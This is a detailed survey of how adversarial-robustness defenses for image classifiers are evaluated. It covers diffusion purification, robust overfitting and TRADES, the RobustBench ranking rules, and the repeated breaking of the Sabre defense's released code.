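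### Why attacks on the base model are not enough

Most of the designers had tested their defenses as Ling and colleagues did in DEEPSEC, on adversarial examples made on the base model $f$. Even a useless $T$ can then seem to help, because slightly changing the image may spoil an attack tuned precisely to $f$.

Croce and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on several defenses:

| Defense and dataset | Base alone | Defended, attack made on the base model | Defended, attack made on the defense |
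|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| AID-purifier, SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |
| HD, CIFAR-10 | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| Contrastive purification, CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| Closed-loop control, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 34.5% | 5.6% |

Every defense in the table appears to improve robust accuracy under the attack on the base model. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the second attack turns that gain into a loss for every defense except closed-loop control, whose base model had no robust accuracy to lose. AID-purifier still seems useful on the SVHN house-number dataset, but its base model there is unusually weak. Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training can reach more than 40% robust accuracy on that dataset, and a longer attack reduced the defended system to 25.0%.

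AutoAttack's default setting made the problem worse by returning the original image, not the best attempt, whenever the attack failed to fool the network. SODEF's base model resists the attack on 53.9% of the images, so at least that share reached SODEF unchanged. SODEF could score below its base model only by mislabeling clean images that the base model gets right, so a test of this kind can hardly detect harm from an added defense.

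Croce and colleagues instead used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and kept all the altered images, even those that failed to fool the base model. SODEF's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. Both attacks came from the base model, so the drop is due entirely to how the evaluator ran the transfer.

Croce and colleagues adapted their direct attacks to each defense. For SOAP, they averaged the gradient over all the intermediate images that the repair produces, which pushes each of them toward a wrong label. For HD, they attacked a version with five optimization steps instead of the usual 20, and averaged over its random starting points. ADP consists only of ordinary network operations, so they could compute its true gradient, which they averaged over 200 random runs. ADP's designers had instead used BPDA, treating the whole purifier as if it returned the image unchanged.

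Attacks on the base model are still worth running. The anti-adversary defense raises the classifier's confidence in its predicted label without changing the label, so any image that fools the base model also fools the defended system. The claimed 79.2% accuracy under attack came from attacks that use the confidence scores. An attack that uses only labels left accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defense, and adversarial examples made on the base model reduced it to 63.7% in both cases.

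### The price of each classification

The defended systems took between 2 and 518 times as long per image as their base models. Computing time is therefore a confounder, like the extra networks in an ensemble defense. A fair evaluation compares a slow defense with a larger network that takes just as long per image.

Figures collected by Lee and Kim give an idea of what a larger network can do. With the same adversarial training method, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.4% on WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% on WideResNet-70-16. The two numbers in each name are the depth and the width of the network. The running cost grows roughly with depth times width squared, so the larger network costs about

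$$\frac{70}{28}\times\left(\frac{16}{10}\right)^2 = 6.4$$

times as much to run and gains 2.7 points. HD's designers had claimed gains of two to four points at 46 times the cost. Even if the claim had held up, a larger network could have given a similar gain for much less computation.

Slow defenses also take more computation to attack. Lee and Kim used 200 attack steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, which takes 4,000 passes through the defense for every test image. They therefore tested 512 images instead of the full 10,000. A slow defense can score well because evaluators lack the computing power to attack it thoroughly. Testing fewer images also makes its score less precise. With 512 images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

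### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification is the test-time defense that has attracted the most attention since 2022. It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon.$$

The value of $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. A diffusion model, which is a generative network trained to turn noise into natural images, then removes the noise in many small steps, and an unmodified classifier labels the result. The added noise should mask the attacker's change, and the diffusion model should restore a natural image. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much destroys the image's content.

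Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, more than five points above the best network of that size adversarially trained without extra data.

DiffPure takes about 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and storing all of them to compute a gradient needs too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Lee and Kim found that numerical errors made these gradients inaccurate. They calculated gradients from a purifier with fewer steps, then tested the resulting images on the full one. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% under PGD with the adjoint method and 46.8% under PGD with the shortened purifier. The second attack was also stronger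 than AutoAttack, which reduced accuracy to 63.6%.

BPDA does badly here too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to diffusion models making large structural changes even to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression return something close to the original, so treating those purifiers as doing nothing is a fair approximation.

A weak attack can also hide the harm done by a single component. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, uses a guidance term to keep the purified image similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two kinds:

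| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Under BPDA, guidance looks like free clean accuracy. The better attack shows that it costs up to 31.5 points of robustness.

### Mistakes in the attacks, and how many tries to count

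Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that later attacks on these purifiers also had faulty gradients. To save memory, the attack programs recomputed each denoising step instead of storing it, but rounding made the recomputed times drift from the originals. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's usual settings, the error became as large as the gradient. Other programs ignored GDMP's guidance when computing gradients.

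The remaining disagreement is about counting. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same altered image may fail once and succeed on the next try. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing each image once underestimates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit it. These are the results for DiffPure with ordinarily trained classifiers:

| Evaluation | What counts as a failure | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
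|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification fails | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | One purification fails | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification fails | 48.1% | 35.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | 30.9% | 35.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 10 fails at any attack step | – | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | The majority of 10 is wrong | – | 39.5% |

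The attacks in the table differ in length and number of random runs, so small differences between rows mean little. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a rival purifier, reports 45.8% for DiffPure, down from the original 71.3%. The effect of correcting the gradients is clearest in the row with 20 purifications, where an earlier group used the same counting rule and reported 56.3% on the smaller network.

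The 17.2% partly reflects the counting rule. DiffPure sometimes mislabels unaltered images too, and ten tries give it ten chances to do so. Kassis and colleagues report 89.1% clean accuracy from a single try, but without the share of clean images classified correctly in all ten, nobody can tell how many failures the attack caused. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a similar worst-case figure of 14.1% after 100 PGD steps, and notes that the purifier's randomness causes errors on images it otherwise gets right. That experiment took two days on two high-end processors.

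Taking a majority vote over DiffPure's purifications makes the comparison with adversarial training fairer, since both defenses then give one stable answer per image. Using 128 purifications instead of ten raised DiffPure's score from 39.5% to 47.7%, but increased the time to purify one image from 6.5 to 26.5 seconds. Both scores are well below the 66.1% of the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so each score has a standard error of about three points, but that error is too small to explain the gap.

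In the same re-evaluation, GDMP's accuracy fell to 16.8% under a majority vote of ten. MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a claimed accuracy of 92.7% on the smaller network. Its accuracy fell to 25.8% under a majority vote of 128 once the attack included the guidance gradients.

### The purifier on an adversarially trained classifier

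All these results are for ordinary classifiers, which have almost no robust accuracy without the purifier. The purifier therefore helps them, though much less than Nie and colleagues had believed. They had also reported that DiffPure improves adversarially trained classifiers. Lee and Kim tested this by switching purification on and off, using a purifier with only five denoising steps, short enough for them to attack it directly:

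| Adversarially trained base model | No purification | Moderate noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.3% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues' network | 69.0% | 58.2% | 53.0% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The TRADES network's drop in accuracy with moderate noise is too small to be sure of. For the stronger network, purification lowered accuracy by 11 to 16 points. Part of this drop may be due to a shorter attack on the base model, because elsewhere in the study Lee and Kim used 20 PGD steps against adversarially trained networks and 200 against purifiers. But the base model keeps 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a shorter attack can't explain at least about eight points of the drop.

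Lee and Kim don't explain the loss, but purification may blur or replace details that the adversarially trained network had learned to use. The same kind of purifier adds about 50 points to an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 but makes a good adversarially trained network worse, a pattern already seen with ME-Net.

In one test, Kassis and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.8%. The same attack reduced accuracy to 2.7% when DiffPure was used with an ordinary classifier. The attack makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity instead of by a maximum change per pixel. Adversarial training had prepared the classifier for a different kind of change, and there is no result for that classifier without DiffPure, so this test is weak evidence of what either part contributes.

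Evaluation practice in 2026 is still uneven. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step, as Lee and Kim recommend, but uses AutoAttack to compare the purifier with adversarial training. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against DiffPure, so this comparison probably favors the purifier.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) mainly studies whether purification can strip protective changes from images, but it also tests purifiers as a defense for classifiers. It attacks an ordinary classifier with AutoAttack and then passes the resulting images through each purifier, a setup it describes as non-adaptive. The classifier alone has 0% accuracy under attack. With the best purifier, EditorClean, accuracy is 65.6% under attack and 69.0% on clean images. The small gap between these two scores shows that EditorClean removes changes that were made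 without taking it into account. An attack computed through both EditorClean and the classifier could give a very different result.

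## Adversarial training methods compared under equal training settings

Many papers propose a change to adversarial training, such as a new loss or a new way of making the training examples. These methods can't be tested without adversarial training, so the natural baseline is the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The confounders are ordinary training choices, such as training time, network size and the amount of data. Two studies in 2020 found that some of these choices affect robust accuracy more than most of the proposed methods do.

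### Training for too long

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing PGD training for too long makes a network less robust on test images, which they call robust overfitting. Longer ordinary training usually improves a classifier's accuracy on test images, or at least does not reduce it. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first cut, the network had 56.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. By the end of training, its accuracy under this attack was 48.6%, although its loss on altered training images had continued to fall.

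It happened on all four datasets they tried. Rice and colleagues report error rates, and these are the corresponding accuracies:

| Dataset | Limit in brightness levels | Best point in training | End of training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet drop is the least certain, because accuracy varied widely over the last five passes. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve, but the network still overfitted and its best accuracy was lower.

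The remedy is early stopping: saving the network at intervals and keeping the version that resists attack best. Rice and colleagues mostly picked that version by its test accuracy, which lets the test set influence the result. To measure the effect, they held out 1,000 training images and picked a version using those instead. That network, a ResNet-18, scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the version with the best test score, so choosing by test accuracy had hardly inflated their figures.

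They also tried the usual cures for overfitting on the same network:

| Remedy | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of the weights ($\ell_1$) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the squared weights ($\ell_2$) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout, which blanks out part of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images labeled by another classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

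Without early stopping, none of the methods beat early stopping alone. With early stopping, only adding extra images made a large difference. These images came from a set of 500,000 originally unlabeled photographs that an ordinary classifier had labeled.

### TRADES and the moment it stopped

The method to beat in 2020 was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues had introduced the year before. Where PGD training uses only altered images, TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for how far an attacker can move the answer away from the one the network gives for that image:

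$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} D(\theta,\,x_i,\,x_i+\delta_i)\Big].$$

$D$ measures how much the network's class probabilities differ between the clean image and the altered one. A larger coefficient $\beta$ favors robustness over clean accuracy.

The TRADES paper reported 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack, which most researchers considered a substantial advance over PGD training. But the released TRADES code cuts the learning rate after 75 epochs and stops one epoch later, when accuracy under attack is near its peak. When Rice and colleagues trained for longer with the same code, this accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end. They then stopped PGD training early too, and it reached 57.7% under the attack used in the TRADES paper. Under their own, slightly stronger version of the attack,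 PGD training scored 56.8% and TRADES scored 55.0%.

TRADES no longer had an advantage over PGD training when both were stopped at a good point. Comparing the early-stopped TRADES network with a PGD network trained to the end would have shown a gain of eight points, nearly all of it due to when training stopped. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains from almost all recent improvements to PGD training.

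Rice and colleagues describe both networks as WideResNet-28-10, but RobustBench lists the released TRADES network as the deeper WideResNet-34-10. A deeper network would have favored TRADES, so the discrepancy doesn't weaken their conclusion.

### Twenty-one papers, three values of weight decay

If TRADES already stopped early and PGD training caught up by doing the same, either the TRADES loss contributes nothing or something else differed between the two. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods to see what else varied.

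Almost every training setting differed across the 21 papers. Training lasted between 30 and 300 passes through CIFAR-10, with batches of 32 to 256 images, and only two papers stopped training early. For weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update, four papers used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Authors rarely discuss weight decay when they compare methods, and its effect on clean accuracy is small.

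Pang and colleagues then varied one setting at a time in PGD training, with pixel changes limited to eight brightness levels. The results here are for a WideResNet-34-10. Their PGD attack used ten steps and five random starts.

| Change from the default setting | Attack | Default | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | AutoAttack | 52.2% | 46.4% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | PGD | 56.6% | 49.5% |
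| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD with momentum | AutoAttack | 52.2% | 45.8% |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | PGD | 56.6% | 50.2% |
| Batches of 512, learning rate raised to match | PGD | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | AutoAttack | 52.2% | 53.0% |
| Learning rate raised gradually over the first 10 passes | AutoAttack | 52.2% | 52.0% |

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label.

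Clean accuracy barely changed with weight decay, going from 86.1% to 85.9%, so someone tuning weight decay on clean images could have chosen any of the three values. Smaller values also made the network learn faster and overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues checked whether cutting the learning rate too late explained their lower robustness. They cut it much earlier for the two smaller values, before overfitting began, and 0.0005 still gave the more robust network.

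Rice and colleagues also studied weight decay, as a penalty on squared weights, but did not notice this. According to Pang and colleagues, Rice's group tried 0.0005 and four larger values, each ten times the last. It did not test the two smaller values that 13 of the 21 papers used.

These effects are larger than the differences between leading methods. Pang and colleagues list four networks from the top of the AutoAttack ranking at the time, all trained without extra data at a limit of eight brightness levels. They scored between 52.8% and 53.7%. The smallest weight decay in the table above lowers the score by 5.8 points under the same attack, about six times that spread. PIAT's gains of up to five points are also small enough that a poorly chosen weight decay could produce or erase them.

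For one of the 21 methods, the result also depends on the attack used for testing. This method stops the training attack on each image soon after the image fools the network, which makes the training examples easier. When Pang and colleagues added it to PGD training, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.3% and accuracy under PGD fell by only half a point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by two points, from 52.2% to 50.2%. Yet the network released with the paper that proposed the method scores 53.5% on RobustBench, above the original TRADES network. Its rank can't show whether the easier examples helped or other choices made up for their harm.

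### TRADES and PGD training with the same weight decay

The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training. Their comparison had equalized the stopping point but not this setting. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values, though they present the results in separate tables and don't draw out the comparison. Put together, their AutoAttack results for the WideResNet-34-10 are:

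| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| **PGD training** | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| **TRADES** | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES is better in both columns, by 2.2 points in the first and 1.6 in the second. But TRADES with the weight decay from its own code loses to PGD training with the weight decay that Rice and colleagues used. If $R$ is the robust accuracy for a method and a weight decay in units of 0.0001, the unequal comparison splits into

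$$R_{\text{TRADES},2}-R_{\text{PGD},5} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{TRADES},2}-R_{\text{PGD},2})}_{+2.2} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{PGD},2}-R_{\text{PGD},5})}_{-3.5} = -1.3.$$

The TRADES method adds 2.2 points, but the setting it was trained with lowers the result by 3.5. Rice and colleagues were right that most of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from stopping early, but the tie they reported understated the method, because that setting is unrelated to the TRADES loss.

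TRADES's remaining advantage in robust accuracy comes with lower accuracy on clean images. With a weight decay of 0.0005, it labeled 84.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 86.1% for PGD training. The two methods may only be making different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy, and checking this would require training TRADES with several values of $\beta$. On a network twice as wide, the robust advantage at the higher weight decay shrank to one point.

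The two rows may also differ in training length. Pang and colleagues trained their PGD networks for 110 passes. They say their best TRADES networks differ from the original only in weight decay, which suggests they trained those for the original 76 passes.

A released network can also score differently from a rerun of its own recipe. The TRADES designers' released network scores 53.1% under AutoAttack, but Pang and colleagues got 51.9% when they reran the original settings. With the larger weight decay, they averaged 54.3% over five runs, which is 2.4 points above their own rerun but only 1.2 above the released network. The rerun is the better baseline for measuring what a setting does, because the same people trained both versions with the same code.

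### Equal settings can be unfair too

Using a weight decay of 0.0005 for every method would have been fair to TRADES, which did better with it, but unfair to some of the activation functions that Pang and colleagues tested. Four of the seven alternatives to the usual function did much worse with this default and needed a weight decay of 0.00005. One of the four, ELU, came within 1.5 points of the usual function at 0.00005 but would have looked far worse at the default.

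Mądry raised the same problem with DEEPSEC's single training schedule. As with the rebuilt defenses, it is better to give each method an equal search for settings than to give every method the same settings. Pang and colleagues recommend either careful tuning on validation images or a long-tested common setup. The common setup requires less tuning, but it suits methods that resemble the one it was tuned for.

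### TRADES runs that overstate robustness

Even with good settings, a single training run can give a misleading estimate of a method's robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that two TRADES runs differing only in their random starting point could end with very different results. In some runs, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was far above accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the gap came from AutoAttack's one black-box component, which suggests gradient masking. The value of $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate all influenced how often this happened.

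*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of the evaluation literature with its own testing software, lists five contradictions in the field. One is that users treat TRADES as safe, although the 2024 results contradict this. The conflict is smaller than it seems because only some TRADES runs show gradient masking. The finding is therefore a reason to check each run, but it doesn't discredit every TRADES result.

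The networks that Pang and colleagues trained show no sign of gradient masking. Their five TRADES runs at the standard limit had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points under AutoAttack. In the two-by-two table, TRADES with the higher weight decay scored 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and PGD training scored 4.4 points lower. If TRADES had caused gradient masking, its drop should have been larger than that of PGD training.

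Gradient masking can mislead early stopping. Evaluators usually keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy. If gradients become less useful to the attack at some point in training, PGD accuracy rises, and evaluators select the checkpoint whose robustness is most overstated. Running a short black-box attack on the candidate checkpoints before choosing one would catch the worst cases.

### What RobustBench holds equal

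The attack, at least, has become fairly standard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a ranking that tests every network with AutoAttack, at a limit of eight brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and uses the standard loss.
2. The same attack with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's raw scores.
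3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that searches at random instead of using gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. The combined attack needs no tuning for each network, and RobustBench's organizers run it themselves. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the ranking uses the lower score.

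RobustBench accepts only defenses that its fixed attack can handle. The network must have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and not run an optimization while classifying. RobustBench still listed these three rules in November 2025. They exclude thermometer encoding, Barrage of Random Transforms, DiffPure and most of the test-time defenses that Croce had tested with other colleagues.

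The rules don't exclude every defense that masks gradients. k-WTA satisfies them and entered with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When the RobustBench team ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The same warning would flag many of the unstable TRADES runs.

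AutoAttack's scores are still upper estimates of robustness. Talluri cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This matters most when two networks have similar scores, since a better attack could reverse their ranking.

### What the ranking still mixes

RobustBench compares networks that are already trained. To enter, a method needs a public paper and a trained network, which the organizers test without retraining. Each score therefore reflects the combined effect of the training method, the settings, the size of the network and the data. RobustBench flags extra training data because it gives a clear advantage, and lists each network's architecture so that readers can compare networks with similar architectures.

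Two networks from the current list show how much this matters. The original TRADES network has 53.1% robust accuracy, and a much larger one from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a 2020 study of training settings by Gowal and colleagues, has 65.9%. The second is 12.8 points higher. Gowal's group also submitted other networks, and a table from about late 2020 on RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, marks which of them used extra data. Those intermediate networks break the difference into steps:

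| Source | Network | Extra data | Robust accuracy | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | No | 53.1% | – |
| Gowal's group | WideResNet-34-20 | No | 56.8% | +3.7 |
| Gowal's group | WideResNet-70-16 | No | 57.1% | +0.3 |
| Gowal's group | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 65.9% | +8.7 |

More than two thirds of the difference comes from extra data. The 3.7 points gained in the first step come from a network twice as wide and changed training settings, so they don't measure an improved method either. Comparing the first and last rows therefore gives very little evidence about which training procedure is better.

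Network size matters more than the 0.3-point difference suggests, because the larger of those two networks takes only about 1.3 times as much computation to run. The gains are larger across a wider range of sizes. With the training method of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 67.3%, and a WideResNet-70-16, which takes about 6.4 times as much computation, reaches 70.7%. Gowal's networks with extra data gained 3.1 points between the same two sizes.

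Generated images make it harder to label which entries use extra data. In a 2021 copy of the ranking, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list an entry as using no extra data even though it trained on a million synthetic images. This label makes some sense if the image generator learned only from the original training set, because no new photographs enter the process. But synthetic images can raise the score almost as much as real ones. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.6% with real extra images and 64.2% with generated ones. Gowal's network of the same size reached 57.1% with neither, although it also trained with different augmentation.

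A small network trained on enough generated images can be more robust than a much larger one. A ResNet-18 from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* has 58.5% robust accuracy, more than Gowal's WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data. A reader who filtered out every model marked as using extra data would still see both and could credit the difference to the training method.

### The ranking in 2026

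A WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, ranks first among the downloadable CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and colleagues list with the RobustBench software. The list may be missing more recent methods, since its newest CIFAR-10 networks date from 2024 and, as of September 2025, ecosyste.ms gave 31 March 2025 as the date of the last code change.

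A smaller network from the same 2024 paper, a WideResNet-82-8, is third with 71.6%. Computation grows roughly with depth times width squared, so this network should need less than a third as much as the WideResNet-70-16 that scored 70.7%. Size alone can't explain its higher score, but the list has no column for training data, so it's unclear whether the method or the data is responsible.

Second place gives a cleaner comparison. MeanSparse changes a network after training, so an evaluator can compare the network with and without it, as with the test-time defenses. The list includes both versions for two architectures:

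| Architecture | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 68.9% |

Clean accuracy is almost the same in each pair. If MeanSparse started from the listed networks, as the matching architectures suggest, it added no robustness to either, and it ranks second because one of those networks was already strong enough to rank first.

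Measuring how much clean accuracy a defense loses also requires a fair baseline. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table includes one undefended network, an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, although *VanillaBench* (2026) says RobustBench offers none. The top robust network comes within 1.1 points of that clean accuracy, but it takes about nine times as much compute to run, and an ordinary network of its size might do better than 94.8%. *VanillaBench* finds that newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy relative to undefended networks than early ones did, but still lose a substantial amount, especially on CIFAR-100.

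The 2020 finding that early stopping matches nearly every improvement on PGD training no longer holds. Later that year, adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training, reached 56.2% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-34-10 without extra data, 3.1 points above the released TRADES network. It leads by only 2.2 points when compared with TRADES as retrained by Pang and colleagues with better weight decay. Poor tuning of the baseline therefore accounts for almost a third of the apparent gain, and the rest may well be real.

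## When the code is released: missing parts, bugs and software that no longer runs

RobustBench avoids the need to rebuild defenses by collecting trained networks, but its rules exclude many of the defenses in the earlier comparisons. For those, an evaluator's best starting point is the designers' code. That code may lack a part, need libraries that nobody can install anymore, or run but give different numbers from the paper. Code that reproduces the paper's numbers may still contain a bug that made those numbers wrong.

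### Sabre and the line that weakened the attack

Sabre, a defense that Diallo and Patras presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, filters noise out of each image and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel limited to eight brightness levels, they reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre and 29% against the leading earlier defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini removed one function call from the released code, and an attack then succeeded on every image.

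The call applied BPDA to the filter, so the attack computed its gradient as if the filter returned each image unchanged. Sabre's filter already had a useful gradient, as its designers had stressed, and BPDA replaced it with a worse one. On MNIST, at a perturbation limit of 0.3, removing BPDA cut accuracy to below 5% under the original seven-step attack and to 0% with 100 steps. Diallo and Patras replied that they had added BPDA only to make sure the defense was differentiable, regardless of implementation details.

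The published results already contained warning signs. Sabre kept 92.66% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any image gray. On a set of spoken commands, it correctly labeled 83.57% of unaltered recordings but 95.68% of those altered by 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 pointed out both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 evaluation checklist and screenshots of the paper.

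Diallo and Patras answered that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which can make altered recordings easier to classify than clean ones. That may be true of those recordings, but an attacker can always leave a recording unaltered, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. They agreed with the theory behind the 0.5 limit but said that no attack is guaranteed to find the adversarial examples. This effectively concedes the objection, because the 92.66% then measures how badly the attack did.

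### Four releases in search of a defense

Diallo and Patras accepted that the first change reduced Sabre's accuracy to 0%. They then released a new version that rounds pixel values before filtering, a step missing from the paper. They told Carlini that rounding had always been part of the defense and was too minor to describe.

Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they wrote their own version, which was meant to be differentiable. The code printed in Carlini's paper shows what went wrong. If $u$ is the pixel value after scaling and $c$ is a small positive constant, the function simplifies to

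$$r(u) = \lfloor u\rfloor - c\,u + \mathbb{1}\big[(1+c)\,u-\lfloor u\rfloor \ge 0.5\big].$$

The first term rounds down, and the last adds one when $u$ should round up. Both are constant between jumps, so the slope there is $-c$. PGD with a per-pixel limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so the negative slope reverses every step, however small $c$ is, and the attack moves away from the adversarial examples.

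Carlini fixed this by applying BPDA to the rounding. Two more releases followed, and he broke each with another small change. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Release | What weakened the attack | Carlini's change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA on a filter that didn't need it | Removed it | 89%, as published | 0% |
| Second | Rounding with a backward slope | Added BPDA to the rounding | – | 0% |
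| Third | Rounding to eight levels, with zero gradient | Skipped the rounding while attacking | 90% | 0% |
| Fourth | Unknown | Reversed the direction of the attack's steps | 100% | 4% |

The second result is the least certain. Diallo and Patras had not supplied a trained CIFAR-10 network, so Carlini trained one with their code. They objected that the defense needed different adjustments for that dataset. The third release included their own trained network, and Carlini broke it the same day. For the fourth, he sent them his adversarial examples, but they did not check them despite several requests.

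On MNIST, the second release kept some robustness. It rounded every pixel to black or white, and the corrected attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But a 2017 paper had reported a 13% success rate against this kind of rounding alone. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time. The robustness therefore came from the black-and-white rounding, which works on MNIST because most pixels are already close to 0 or 1. Raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 has no effect if the defense rounds it back to 0.

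The fourth release removed all the rounding. Diallo and Patras said this version matched their original experiments, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part that they had left out by accident. When Carlini ran the release's PGD evaluation unchanged on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 100%, not the 93% in the paper. The MNIST network no longer worked and had a clean accuracy of 10%.

Anyone who downloaded Sabre in May or June 2024 for a comparison could therefore have tested any of several defenses. In such a case, the evaluator has to give the exact version of the code as well as the name of the paper.

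### A baseline of 30% where about 90% was expected

The Sabre paper also reported 30% accuracy for PGD adversarial training on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Carlini puts the correct figure at over 90% in one place and about 89% in another. Against the 30% baseline, a defense with 92% accuracy under attack would appear to improve on adversarial training by 62 points rather than two or three.

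Diallo and Patras said they had used a public implementation and trained with seven PGD steps per image instead of the usual 40. This could explain the low score, depending on the size of each step. If each step is 0.01, for example, seven steps can change a pixel by at most 0.07, so the network would never train on changes near the limit of 0.3, which 40 steps could reach. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it's right, the 30% is an accurate score for a badly weakened form of adversarial training, much like the one in DEEPSEC.

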